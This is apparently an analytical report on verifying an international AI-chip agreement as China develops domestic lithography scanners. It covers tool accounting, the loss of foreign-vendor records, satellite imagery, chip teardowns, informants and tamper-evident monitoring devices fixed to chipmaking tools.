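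The machine's quality is largely unknown because Aishengna has released no figures for speed or overlay. Capacity's *China's DUV machines threaten ASML's chip monopoly* reports that the machine's designers aimed first at 28 nm chips and left open the option of using multi-patterning to reach 7 nm or 5 nm. The Financial Times compared the Yuliangsheng prototype to the NXT:1950i, an ASML scanner from the late 2000s. Reuters' source said that Aishengna's machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase said that a handful of working scanners is very different from a product that can run reliably over thousands of wafers.

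Most of the scanner's parts are domestic, but some critical ones come from Japan, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, a Ukrainian summary of The Information's report. Delays at local suppliers are holding back production in 2026. The plan for 20 machines in 2027 therefore depends on those suppliers catching up and on Japan continuing to allow the exports.

### The Shenzhen EUV prototype

China's EUV programme is much further from production. In December 2025, Potkin reported in the Reuters investigation *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV scanner. Her main sources were two people who knew the project. The team, which included former ASML engineers, finished the machine in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor because the team couldn't match the size of ASML's scanner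 and built one many times larger to get more power. When Potkin reported on it, the machine could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip.

The managers worked hard to hide the project. One veteran engineer from ASML received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside the laboratory he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Recruits learned that nobody outside was allowed to know what they were building, or even that they were there. Huawei, which coordinates the companies and research institutes involved, kept its teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing. Its chip staff often slept at work during the week, and those on sensitive tasks had limited access to phones.

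The public learned of the machine eight to eleven months after it was finished, depending on what "early 2025" means. In April 2025, when the prototype was apparently already running, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. He may still be right about a commercial machine. Foreign intelligence agencies may have known about the prototype earlier, but the public found out because people close to the project talked to a journalist. A laboratory with one prototype is easier to hide than a plant that regularly ships scanners to fabs.

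The team obtained parts by dismantling older ASML machines and buying from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that concealed the final buyer. It also used export-restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from both EUV and DUV scanners. A camera films each desk, and the graduates receive a bonus when they succeed. If the team does have EUV components, the American officials who accused ASML in 2026 may have been right that such parts had reached China, even if ASML did not send them.

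The hardest part to copy is the optical system. ASML depends on a single company, Germany's Zeiss, for some of its mirrors. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* reports that Chinese suppliers cannot yet make mirrors of the same quality. A research institute in Changchun brought EUV light into the prototype's optics, so the machine could start working, but the optics still needed a lot of refinement.

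Other Chinese groups are working on EUV light sources. In October 2026, Langdao Silex, a start-up from Tsinghua University, demonstrated one that produced just over 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that 90 percent of the source's components are domestic and that the company needs another three to five years to bring it to market. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, or 40 times as much. A group in Harbin has reached around 100 watts with a different design, though the laboratories may measure power at different points. A light source is only one part of a scanner, so the Langdao Silex demonstration does little to bring a complete machine closer.

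### Why foreign scanners will remain in use

Even if Aishengna meets its targets, it will have built only about 25 immersion scanners by the end of 2027. Chinese chipmakers had reportedly bought 343 from ASML by early 2026, so Aishengna's would make up about 7 percent of the combined fleet, and less if ASML delivers more in the meantime. ASML expects to keep selling older DUV models to China, which will account for about 20 percent of its 2026 sales, according to Takshashila Institution's *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026).

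The ASML machines will also keep needing parts and maintenance. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs have prepared for a service ban by using independent engineers and grey-market spare parts.

Chipmakers also have a commercial reason to adopt domestic tools slowly. AI Futures Project argues that an ASML scanner gives a fab more working chips and higher output than a domestic one, so a fab that can get an ASML scanner will prefer it. But a Chinese toolmaker can't fix its machine's faults without running large numbers of real wafers, which requires a fab willing to accept the losses. The government can push fabs to do this, and already does by requiring that half of new equipment be domestic.

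### Shared lines or separate ones

ASML's engineers have a reason to visit a fab as long as it has both ASML and domestic scanners, but they will have no reason to enter separate production lines that use only domestic ones. Which arrangement fabs adopt will depend partly on how well machines from different makers can work together.

*Litho World & Commerce*, an article by the pseudonymous lithography veteran Graphien, explains two ways to measure overlay. Single-machine overlay is the alignment error between two patterns printed by the same scanner. Matched-machine overlay is the error when different scanners print them, and it is nearly twice as large. Fabs usually accept the larger error so they can send a wafer to whichever scanner is free. For the hardest layers of a 7 nm chip, they can reserve a single scanner. They can also run it more slowly, take more measurements, and strip and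 reprint a bad pattern before etching it. All of these measures reduce output.

No overlay figures are public for an ASML scanner paired with a Chinese one, so what follows is inference. Such a pair would probably align layers less accurately than two ASML scanners. Every scanner distorts the image slightly, and scanners of the same make are likely to distort it in more similar ways. ASML can also adjust its own scanners to match each other but has little reason to do the same for a competitor's. Graphien indicates that 7 nm multi-patterning fails when matched-machine overlay reaches about 2.5 nanometres, so there is little room for extra error. Reserving a domestic scanner for one critical layer would help only partly, because that layer would still have to line up with layers printed on ASML machines.

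Domestic scanners are therefore likely to start in shared lines, on layers that tolerate larger errors. This fits Hartware's report that SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT plan to gradually add the new machines to their existing lines. For advanced chips, a separate line would make more sense once Aishengna can supply enough scanners, because all its machines could be matched to each other. It would also be safe from a foreign service ban and keep ASML's engineers away from a competitor's product.

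Just 20 scanners, the number planned for 2027, could complete 260,000 wafers a year at the low rate in the earlier estimate (13,000 finished wafers per scanner). With 65 large chips per wafer and a 20 percent yield, that would be about 3.4 million AI processors, twice Huawei's target for 2026. These figures show the possible scale of production and are not a forecast, because nobody has shown that Aishengna's scanner can print 7 nm chips at all.

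Other foreign vendors might still visit a production line that has no ASML scanners. For example, Tokyo Electron's engineers could have work to do there if the line used the company's etching or deposition tools. Only a line with no foreign tools would give foreign vendors no reason to enter.

### When a line could run without foreign tools

In November 2025, McGuire estimated that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than 90 nm chips, a generation first sold in 2004. Most published forecasts are for lithography scanners rather than complete production lines. Since lithography has the lowest domestic share, the date for a suitable Chinese scanner is probably close to the earliest date for a complete line.

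The table combines forecasts and official targets. The UBS estimates come from TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*, and the Shenzhen dates come from Potkin. The rest come from AI Futures Project and include its own forecasts. Where a source gave a number of years, the table shows the equivalent dates.

| Who | When made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip executives and academics (proposed target) | 2026 | Trial operation of an all-domestic 7 nm line | By 2030 |
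| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | March 2026 | Fully domestic DUV scanners | By 2030 |
| UBS analysts | September 2026 | High-volume manufacturing of immersion scanners | 2028–2031 |
| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | Large-scale 7 nm production on domestic immersion scanners | 2032–2038 |
| Chinese government (target) | Reported December 2025 | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the Shenzhen project | December 2025 | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
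| ASML's chief executive | 2024 | Catching up with ASML | 2034–2039 |
| UBS analysts | September 2026 | A viable EUV scanner | After 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | Large-scale 5 nm production on domestic EUV scanners | 2037–2044 |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. A prototype can make a few working chips years before a fab can use it profitably. According to heise online, ASML had its first EUV prototype in 2001, but chipmakers didn't use its machines for commercial production until 2018 or 2019. The UBS estimate for immersion scanners is also vague, because it could refer to building the machines in volume or to using them to make chips in volume, and TNW doesn't specify 7 nm.

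The methods differ too. AI Futures Project assumes that China will take about as long as ASML and the wider industry did, and it calculates the date in two ways. The first counts from the start of each effort. The global industry took 30 years to get from its first DUV machine in 1988 to 7 nm production in 2018, and adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. The second counts from China's best current machine. AI Futures Project judges that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype was similar to ASML's scanners of 2007. ASML shipped a 7 nm-capable scanner eight years after 2007, and TSMC began 7 nm production after eleven. Adding those intervals to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036.

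The start of production at Aishengna moves the dates in the second calculation one year earlier. If its 2026 machine matches the NXT:1950i, which the paper says ASML shipped in 2009, the same gaps give 2032 to 2035. That change is small compared with the uncertainty about whether the two machines are equivalent.

China might move faster than ASML did because it knows which technical approaches worked, can take ASML's scanners apart and has generous state funding. It might move more slowly because its suppliers are less experienced and its chipmakers have less to teach a toolmaker than TSMC and Intel did. AI Futures Project discusses these factors but doesn't quantify them, and it presents its dates as a starting point for other forecasts.

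UBS analysts used patents to place China roughly where ASML was in 2004. They compared light sources and lasers, but the Shenzhen team's main difficulty is with optics. Patents also reveal little about work that a state keeps secret. The Chinese targets are weak evidence for a different reason, which is that officials and executives may set ambitious dates to attract money and pressure suppliers.

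The earlier dates may matter more for a treaty than the commercial forecasts. A state that wanted AI chips outside an agreement could accept slow scanners and a poor yield, as China already does with multi-patterning. A trial 7 nm line could become a problem for inspectors around 2030, even if a profitable one is years further away. By then Aishengna may have delivered scores of scanners, and inspectors who had not recorded them from the start would have to reconstruct the count from China's own records.

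## What evidence is lost when the toolmaker is domestic, and what remains?

To check a state's declaration, inspectors would keep a tool account, which is a running count of its chipmaking tools. For each type of machine, the figures must satisfy one equation:

tools installed = opening stock + tools made + tools imported − tools exported − tools scrapped

The opening stock is the number of machines in the country on the day the agreement takes effect. It has to include machines in storage as well as installed ones. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) point out in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that a buyer can have a tool delivered to a warehouse and move it into any fab later.

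For China's immersion scanners, outsiders have a reasonable figure only for imports. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft counts 343 machines that Chinese-owned fabs bought from ASML. According to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (*美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*), the count leaves out foreign-owned fabs in China and doesn't subtract machines that have been retired or re-exported. The only public figures for domestically made scanners are production plans that journalists have reported.

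The table shows who, apart from the state itself, could confirm each term.

| Term | Tools from a foreign vendor | Tools from a domestic toolmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | The vendor, from sales and service records | Nobody, though inspectors can count the machines they find |
| Made | The vendor, from factory records kept abroad | Nobody |
| Imported | The vendor and its government | Does not apply, except to imported components |
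| Exported | Customs in the buyer's country, and sometimes the vendor | Customs in the buyer's country |
| Scrapped | Sometimes the vendor, from service and parts records | Nobody, unless inspectors watch |

When the toolmaker is domestic, inspectors mainly lose the foreign vendor's record of each machine it built. A state can hide an ASML scanner, but it can't erase ASML's record of building it. When US officials suspected in 2026 that an EUV scanner had reached China, they could at least question the manufacturer (Chen 2026, *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China*). If the scanner is domestic, inspectors may not know that it exists.

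Suppose a state starts with 300 immersion scanners and reports that in one year it made 20, imported 10, exported none and scrapped 8 (all figures are illustrative). That should leave 322, which is the number inspectors find in the declared fabs. If the toolmaker actually built 24 and sent four to an undeclared building, the account still balances, because the state left those four out of both the production figure and the list of installed machines. If a foreign vendor had built those four, its ledger would show four deliveries that the state had not declared.

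The state could also hide four machines by reporting 12 as scrapped when it had destroyed only eight. Baker suggests that inspectors or unattended surveillance equipment monitor the destruction. For AI chips, he suggests compulsory storage as an alternative, since the chips may be obsolete by the time they are released. Storage would hardly work for a scanner, which may last 30 years.

Even an honest state couldn't prove that it had built no more machines than it declared. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that tracking new chip production is feasible because so few companies are involved, and would become substantially harder if the supply chain spread out. The paper classes the loss of that ability as difficult to reverse. One reason may be that inspectors who arrive late cannot watch the assembly of machines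 that already exist.

### Why two domestic records may be worth only one

Inspectors can tolerate imperfect sources if the sources fail for different reasons. Suppose that a toolmaker's sales records and a fab's purchase records would each miss a particular violation 30 percent of the time. If the two are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in the other no more likely, the chance that both miss it is:

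0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9 percent

If the two always fail together, the chance is 30 percent, and the second set of records adds nothing. For cases in between, where p is the chance that each channel misses and r is the correlation between their failures:

chance that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two sets of records each have a 30 percent chance of missing a violation, and the correlation between their failures is 0.5, the chance that both miss it is 19.5 percent. If the records always fail together, the chance stays at 30 percent even with a third set. Adding an independent source with the same miss rate, such as an informant, would reduce that to 9 percent. An inspectorate should therefore look for one source outside the state's control before it collects more paperwork from inside.

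A domestic toolmaker and a domestic fab are likely to fail together as sources of evidence when the state organises the cheating, because it can give both the same instructions. In China the two sides also have close business ties. *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) reports that Huawei backs important lithography suppliers and helps connect them with chipmakers such as SMIC. Patel and colleagues describe Huawei as controlling companies that make materials, equipment, optics and chips. The state also owns many of the buyers. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that state-owned enterprises provided most of the five big foreign toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024.

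Domestic records still have some value. A company that cheats without the state's knowledge could not easily alter its trading partners' books. Even a state that coordinates everyone has to keep its story consistent, and Baker describes two that failed to do so. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, that some suspicious material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Iran said that nothing had happened at a site during a certain period, but inspectors had satellite images, which Iran didn't control, showing activity there.

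Evidence from foreign vendors has limits too. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, accuse SMIC of telling its suppliers that it wanted tools for 28 nm chips and then using them for 7 nm. They add that some of the suppliers' employees may have known and ignored it. Most deposition, etching and measurement tools can plausibly serve both generations, so a sales record can't show which one a tool is used for. A switch to domestic tools therefore mainly removes evidence that a machine exists, since foreign vendors were already a poor source on what it makes.

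### Which of Baker's measures need an independent supplier

Baker groups his measures against secret chip production according to the route a cheat might take. The table below instead sorts them by whether they rely on a supplier that the inspected state doesn't control.

| Measure | Needs an independent supplier? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring suppliers' sales of tools and materials | Yes | Complete sales records |
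| Checking what a fab buys | Yes, to confirm the fab's records | Access to the fab's accounts |
| Cameras and perimeter monitoring at a supplier | No, if the inspectorate runs them | Knowing where the supplier's plants are |
| Instruments on tools or their power supply | No | Devices that the state can't falsify |
| Searching declared fabs for extra machines and hidden rooms | No | Access to the whole building |
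| Portal monitoring at fabs | No | Permanent staff or equipment at every exit |
| Watching the destruction of old tools | No | Advance notice |
| National technical means | No | Something visible or audible from a distance |
| Challenge inspections | No | A suspicion about a particular site |
| Interviews and tips | No | People who know and are willing to talk |

Inspectors lose the least evidence at declared fabs, where they can still walk through the building and count the tools. They lose more when they look for undeclared fabs, because a challenge inspection must start from a suspicion, and without suppliers' sales records nearly all suspicions must come from intelligence agencies or informants.

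### Satellite images of fabs

Huawei's fab network is the best-documented case of outsiders mapping Chinese chipmaking from a distance. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues combined satellite images with corporate ownership records to argue that Huawei was using nominally separate companies to get around US export controls. They found that Pengjin, a company free to import foreign equipment, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, an advanced chipmaker under US restrictions. They also identified a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that carries wafers between buildings, joining a restricted SMIC fab to an unrestricted one.

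Overhead images show the bridge between the two fabs but not the wafers on it. Patel and colleagues consider it obvious that the fabs share production. This is plausible, since nobody builds such a track for no purpose, but the images don't prove it or show how many tools either fab has.

Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. This is the article's most useful number, and they relied partly on company reports for estimates of this kind. If the network switched to domestic suppliers, its buildings would look the same in satellite images, but foreign toolmakers' accounts would no longer reflect the equipment inside.

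In May 2025, the Financial Times reported on part of the network, three plants in Guanlan, a suburb of Shenzhen. According to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, the newspaper used satellite images, site visits and sources close to the manufacturers. Construction had started in 2022, and rumours about the site had circulated since 2023. One plant formally belonged to the toolmaker SiCarrier and another to a memory maker, but observers widely believed that Huawei controlled both, according to Asia Business Daily. The satellite images could show that a toolmaker's plant had gone up beside two chip plants, but the newspaper needed people to explain who ran them. It did not publish a count of SiCarrier's machines.

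Baker considers satellite images suggestive rather than conclusive in most nuclear cases. In monitoring chipmaking tools, they are useful mainly for finding new buildings. A new fab covers a large site and takes years to build, but adding a scanner to an existing fab does not change how the roof looks. Similarly, Koopmanschap and Barten report that analysts recognise data centres from above by their cooling equipment, and that this method fails when a facility is small enough to use ordinary air conditioning.

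Private researchers can also lose access to satellite images. During the 2026 war with Iran, American satellite companies restricted their images of the Middle East under pressure from the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *How Chinese satellites have boosted Iran’s war effort*. Journalists and researchers turned to Chinese companies, which have close ties to the state. An inspectorate could hardly rely on those companies for images of Chinese fabs, so it would need a source that neither the American nor the Chinese government could cut off.

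### Imports, tenders and company filings

The new Chinese immersion scanners still contain some critical Japanese components, as TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) also notes. If an inspectorate knew which ones, it could use the Japanese suppliers' records to limit the number of scanners that China might have built:

maximum scanners built = (components imported + components already in stock) ÷ components per scanner

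Suppose, for illustration, that each scanner needs two units of a Japanese part, that Japan has exported 60 to China, and that China had none before. China could have built at most 30 scanners. If it declared 20 scanners, the remaining 20 parts could be spares or rejects, or they could be inside ten undeclared machines. Inspectors would have to ask to see the parts.

This is probably the closest remaining substitute for a foreign toolmaker's ledger, since the evidence comes from outside the state. But it may not last. A state can stockpile the part before an agreement or buy it through intermediaries, as the Shenzhen EUV team did. Chinese suppliers are also trying to make their own, and the limit fails as soon as one domestic supplier can produce the part, even badly.

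General trade statistics are less informative. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) found that China's equipment imports were growing more slowly and concentrating in Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing. This helps locate investment by region, but each region has many possible buyers. A fall in imports has also become harder to interpret. Lianhe Zaobao reports that China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026. ASML attributes part of the 2024 peak to late deliveries of older orders. Chinese fabs may also have bought enough machines for now, or begun to switch to domestic ones. The drop could therefore reflect either a slowdown in chipmaking or a successful effort to replace ASML's machines.

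Tenders and company filings can provide direct evidence about domestic tools. A government contract revealed the price and accuracy of SMEE's dry scanner, and company records linked Aishengna to Yuliangsheng through a shared address. A toolmaker's accounts could also show roughly how many tools it has sold. If a company earned 2.2 billion yuan from scanners (an illustrative figure) and charged 110 million yuan for each, as in SMEE's contract, it sold about 20. But the state decides what its companies have to disclose (Aishengna publishes nothing), and it can award sensitive contracts in private.

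### What a dismantled chip reveals

In a teardown, a laboratory opens a finished product and examines its chips under a microscope. On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor that SMIC had made on N+2, its second 7 nm process. TechInsights took the chip apart and published images of its structure. From these and other data, Patel, Ahmad and Xie concluded that N+2 had the density of a true 7 nm process, comparable to the one TSMC introduced in 2018. The teardown was strong evidence because the laboratory had the chip itself and did not need to trust anyone in China.

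The teardown could not establish how many such chips SMIC was able to make. Some commentators put the yield at only 10 percent. Patel and colleagues thought it much higher, because the transistors looked clean and uniform and because their sources in China gave a defect density of about 0.14, presumably per square centimetre. In a simple model, the share of chips without defects is:

yield = e^(−defect density × chip area)

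For an illustrative chip size of one square centimetre, this gives a yield of 87 percent, before subtracting chips that work but are too slow. So even when the chip could be examined in a laboratory, estimates of its yield differed by a factor of almost nine.

The tool and wafer numbers were also hearsay. Patel and colleagues had heard that SMIC owned well over 30 advanced immersion scanners and would put 15 in its first 7 nm fab. They had also heard rumours of a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month for that fab, but considered 30,000 realistic. They acknowledged that they could not validate the Chinese claims.

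A finished chip also reveals little about who built the machines that made it. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concluded that SMIC had clearly used American technology. It inferred this from industry experts' statements that Chinese toolmakers together couldn't supply even 10 percent of the types of advanced equipment that a 7 nm fab needs. That inference will stop working as Chinese tools improve. A laboratory might be able to recognise a domestic scanner from the alignment errors it leaves between layers, but the laboratory would first need reference chips from that scanner.

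Teardowns also depend on getting hold of a chip. Huawei sold its phone to the public and had good reason to advertise it. A state that made AI chips in breach of a treaty would keep them in its own data centres, and a laboratory might never get one to examine.

### Informants, journalists and intelligence agencies

People can reveal activity that satellite images and trade records would not show, such as the trial of a domestic machine inside an existing fab. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times about one such trial, SMIC's trial of the Yuliangsheng scanner. TrendForce relays the newspaper's report that SMIC was using the scanner to make 7 nm-class chips. Reuters likewise learned of the Shenzhen EUV prototype from people who knew the project.

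Media reports also produce false leads. In March 2025, Chinese media carried claims that Huawei would start trial production with an EUV scanner that year and mass production in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, no primary source confirmed them. A government that opposed an agreement could plant similar stories about its rival.

Researchers disagree about how much verification can rely on informants. Scher and Thiergart think that building a chip supply chain in secret "appears very difficult" and that whistleblower programmes, combined with international regulation, may be enough to detect it. Scher and colleagues see whistleblowers as especially valuable to foreign inspectors, who cannot get the same information any other way, but would use international interviews mainly for spot checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "largely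 independent" layers of verification for large-scale AI development. Three of these are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, with satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements.

For toolmaking, those three layers may be less independent than they look. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people are involved and how loyal they are, and that interviews depend on whether those people can lie undetected. A small, loyal team could defeat both, and a foreign agency would find it hard to recruit informants from it. National intelligence has other methods, such as intercepting communications, so it would probably not fail every time the other two did. A state would also need many more people to make scanners in quantity than to build a prototype, which makes it more likely that someone would inform.

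The nuclear record shows how much inspectors can depend on intelligence agencies. Baker examined the four states where the IAEA investigated sites that proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA began investigating mainly or entirely because of tips from national intelligence services. The exception was Iraq, where the UN Security Council had given inspectors unusually strong powers after the Gulf War. Baker found no case in which the IAEA's ordinary procedures were the main reason for an investigation.

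Four states are a small sample, and it leaves out any facility that nobody has found. Almost none of the investigations took place under the IAEA's stronger modern inspection agreements. It can also be unclear who discovered a facility. Many people believe that an Iranian dissident group exposed Iran's first two secret facilities, but some analysts argue that American intelligence had already told the IAEA about them.

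A tip is of little use unless inspectors can follow it up. Western agencies told the IAEA about Syria's reactor only after Israel had bombed it, and even then the IAEA did not carry out a special inspection, its formal procedure for visiting a suspected undeclared site. Under the standard agreements, the IAEA rarely uses that power without credible evidence of a violation. A chip agreement would need a lower threshold for inspections, because early evidence of a hidden tool is likely to be a single source or an unexplained building.

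### How late the evidence arrived

The delays in the documented Chinese cases ranged from months to years. Each delay in the table runs from the earliest known date of the activity to the detailed public account, although partial reports of Huawei's network appeared before the detailed one.

| Activity | Known to have begun | Detailed public account | Delay | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
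| SMIC's N+2 process | Early 2020 at the latest (development) | September 2023 | At least 3.5 years | Teardown |
| Huawei network's large purchases of foreign tools | After 2022 | October 2024 | Up to about 2 years | Ownership records, company reports and satellite images |
| The Guanlan plants | 2022 (construction) | May 2025 | About 3 years | Satellite images, visits and sources |
| Shenzhen EUV prototype | Early 2025 (completion) | December 2025 | 8–11 months | People who knew the project |

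The delays are only roughly comparable because their starting points differ. A laboratory could not have examined an N+2 chip while SMIC was still developing the process, though CSIS notes that SMIC was selling simpler 7 nm chips by July 2022, and perhaps a year earlier. Intelligence agencies may also have known about any of these projects long before the public did. But China had no treaty obligation to declare them, and Huawei chose to reveal its chip. A state deliberately breaking an agreement would presumably hide its work more carefully.

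In the low case of the earlier estimate, an immersion scanner makes 170,000 good large chips a year. If the four hidden scanners in the example above performed that well, and the state had the other tools to go with them, they would make almost 1.4 million chips in the two years before anyone noticed. Inspectors would then have to find the chips as well as the machines.

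## Could monitoring devices fixed to the tools replace vendor data?

An inspectorate could use monitoring devices to measure how heavily a declared tool is used, probably more precisely than a vendor can work out from spare parts. The devices would provide no direct evidence of a scanner that the state had never declared. They could therefore replace much of what a vendor learns by servicing a tool, but not the vendor's record of having built it.

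Few researchers have worked on the idea. Baker suggests "in-line instrumentation" for chipmaking machines but doesn't describe a design. Scher and colleagues are more specific, but about data centres, where they would allow tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The designs for chipmaking tools discussed here are mostly inferences from how the tools work and from research on monitoring AI chips.

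### What a device could measure

The laser's pulses are the most useful thing to count on an immersion scanner, because the scanner cannot print a wafer without them. A small detector beside the beam could count the pulses without recording the pattern they print, and a second sensor could count wafers as the loading robot brings them in. Dividing the pulse count by the wafer count would give the number of pulses used each time a wafer passes through the scanner, which is the main uncertainty when a vendor uses worn laser parts to estimate output.

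Other signals are less precise but could confirm these two. The stage, which carries the wafer under the lens, stops and starts many times during each pass, and a motion sensor on the frame could detect this rhythm. A power meter is cheaper and easier to fit, but it shows little more than whether the scanner is off, idle or working. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 monitoring and enforcement mechanisms, finds a similar weakness in data centres, where power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

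A device could also check that the scanner has not moved. Scher and Thiergart describe how an AI chip could prove its location by replying to servers in known places, since replies from farther away take longer to arrive. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives one millisecond after the server sends its request places the device within 100 kilometres of the server. That would expose a move from Shanghai to Shenzhen but not one across the street. A seal between the scanner and the floor, or a motion sensor with its own battery, would work better for short moves.

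Process tools give off comparable signals. For each wafer or batch, an etching or deposition machine pumps out its chamber, lets in gases and often switches on a plasma. Inspectors could count these cycles from the gas flow or the power drawn. They would learn little about the type of chip this way, but could compare the counts with the number of scanner passes. In multi-patterning, etching usually follows each exposure, so if a fab's etchers handled far more wafers than its scanners had exposed, some of the wafers may have come from a scanner without a monitoring device. Some etching steps need no exposure, so inspectors would first have to learn the fab's normal ratio of etches to exposures.

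Even perfect counts would not show directly how many AI chips a fab had made. Suppose that a wafer of AI processors needs 36 immersion passes, as in the earlier estimate, and a wafer of simpler chips needs six (an illustrative figure). Then:

wafers started = AI wafers + simpler wafers

immersion passes = (36 × AI wafers) + (6 × simpler wafers)

If the devices record 1.92 million passes in a year, the fab could have made 20,000 AI wafers and 200,000 simpler ones, or 30,000 and 140,000. Inspectors can tell these cases apart if they also know how many wafers the fab began processing. The total is 220,000 in the first case and 170,000 in the second. To get it, they would need a counter at the start of the production line as well as on the scanners.

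The result still depends on the fab's description of its own process. If the simpler wafers took five passes each instead of the declared six, 220,000 wafers and 1.92 million passes would mean about 26,000 AI wafers, a third more than declared. An error of 1 percent in the sensors' count of passes would change the estimate by only about 640 AI wafers. Wasil and colleagues propose inspections inside the fab to establish what kinds of chip it makes, and these would therefore help more than better sensors.

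### The tool's own data or separate sensors

Fabs already collect many of these numbers. Tools send data to the factory's computers through standard interfaces. SEMI (2025), the industry association that writes the standards, describes two that run side by side. The older, SECS/GEM, carries commands, events and status messages. SEMI extended it to track wafers and their carriers when the industry moved to 300-millimetre wafers in the late 1990s, and toolmakers had to comply. The newer, Equipment Data Acquisition, carries large volumes of sensor data to any factory system that subscribes to it.

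Together, the standards cover much of what an inspectorate would want. Kontron AIS's *SEMI E90*, a supplier's guide to the wafer-tracking standard, explains that a tool reports each wafer's path through the machine, so the factory's computer can tell how far processing has got. SEMI's E134 standard sets out how software can request events, faults and continuous measurements through a named "data collection plan". A treaty could specify such a plan line by line, so that the host knew exactly which data would leave the tool. E134 also provides for the tool to warn its users when its workload, including data collection, slows it below the supplier's limits. A host could use that warning to spot interference from monitoring.

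The most revealing data concerns masks, the plates that carry the circuit patterns. Kontron AIS also describes a related standard, E109, for tracking masks, mostly on lithography tools. If inspectors knew which mask the scanner used for each pass, they could identify the product being made and would not have to infer the mix of chips from totals. A chipmaker would be very unlikely to hand over that record. It might accept a label that only separated masks for AI chips from all others, but the fab would write that label itself.

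These interfaces were designed for honest users. E132, SEMI's standard on access to tool data, lets the toolmaker choose anything from no restrictions to very detailed ones, and does not require encryption once a connection is open. An earlier edition assumed a setting, such as a closed factory network, where nobody would attack the interface. A treaty could not rely on that assumption, because the network's owner might be the one cheating. Newer standards are stricter about security. Under one that SEMI published in October 2024, suppliers report the operating system and version on each computer they connect to the fab's network. An inspectorate could use these reports to notice an unexpected change of software, although each report would come from the computer under suspicion.

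Domestic toolmaking makes the problem worse because the toolmaker writes the software that counts the wafers, and the state can order the toolmaker to leave some out. A digital signature added afterwards would only certify the false number. A Chinese fab would have to alter a foreign company's software to do the same on an ASML scanner. Ansari reaches a similar conclusion about AI chips, whose built-in performance counters are the cheapest way to meter use but the weakest against a determined adversary, because engineers designed them for debugging and software can access them.

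Separate sensors don't depend on the toolmaker's software, but they collect less detail than it does and must not disturb the machine. A scanner must stay precisely aligned, so a fab could reasonably refuse an attachment that added heat or vibration.

The two sources would work best together. The tool's own data would describe what the machine did in each batch, and the sensors would provide a total to check those records against. Baker and colleagues propose this division for AI data centres, where operators would declare their computing work and inspectors would compare it with a total estimated from power meters and similar sensors.

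### One reading, from sensor to inspectorate

A scanner that prints 275 wafers an hour for 80 percent of a day would complete 5,280 passes. At 40,000 pulses per pass (the illustrative middle figure from earlier), its laser would fire about 211 million times.

The sensors sit in a sealed housing on the scanner. The seal shows whether anyone has opened the housing, but doesn't prevent it. At the end of each day, the device writes a record containing its identity number, the date, the two totals and a serial number for the record. It then signs the record by computing a code from the contents with a secret key stored in the device. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if even one digit has changed. A gap in the serial numbers shows that a record is missing.

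The device stores a copy of each record in its own memory, in case the network fails, and gives another to the fab, which reads it and forwards it to the inspectorate. The device should sign its records so that the fab can't change them undetected, but leave them unencrypted so that the fab can see what it is sending. The fab can then encrypt the records to keep outsiders from reading them.

This arrangement fails if the host obtains the secret key. Scher and Thiergart identify the same weakness in location checks on AI chips, where anyone who extracts a chip's key can fake its position. With the key from a scanner's device, the host could forge flawless records while the scanner did something else. Designers would probably have the device erase its key when someone opens the housing.

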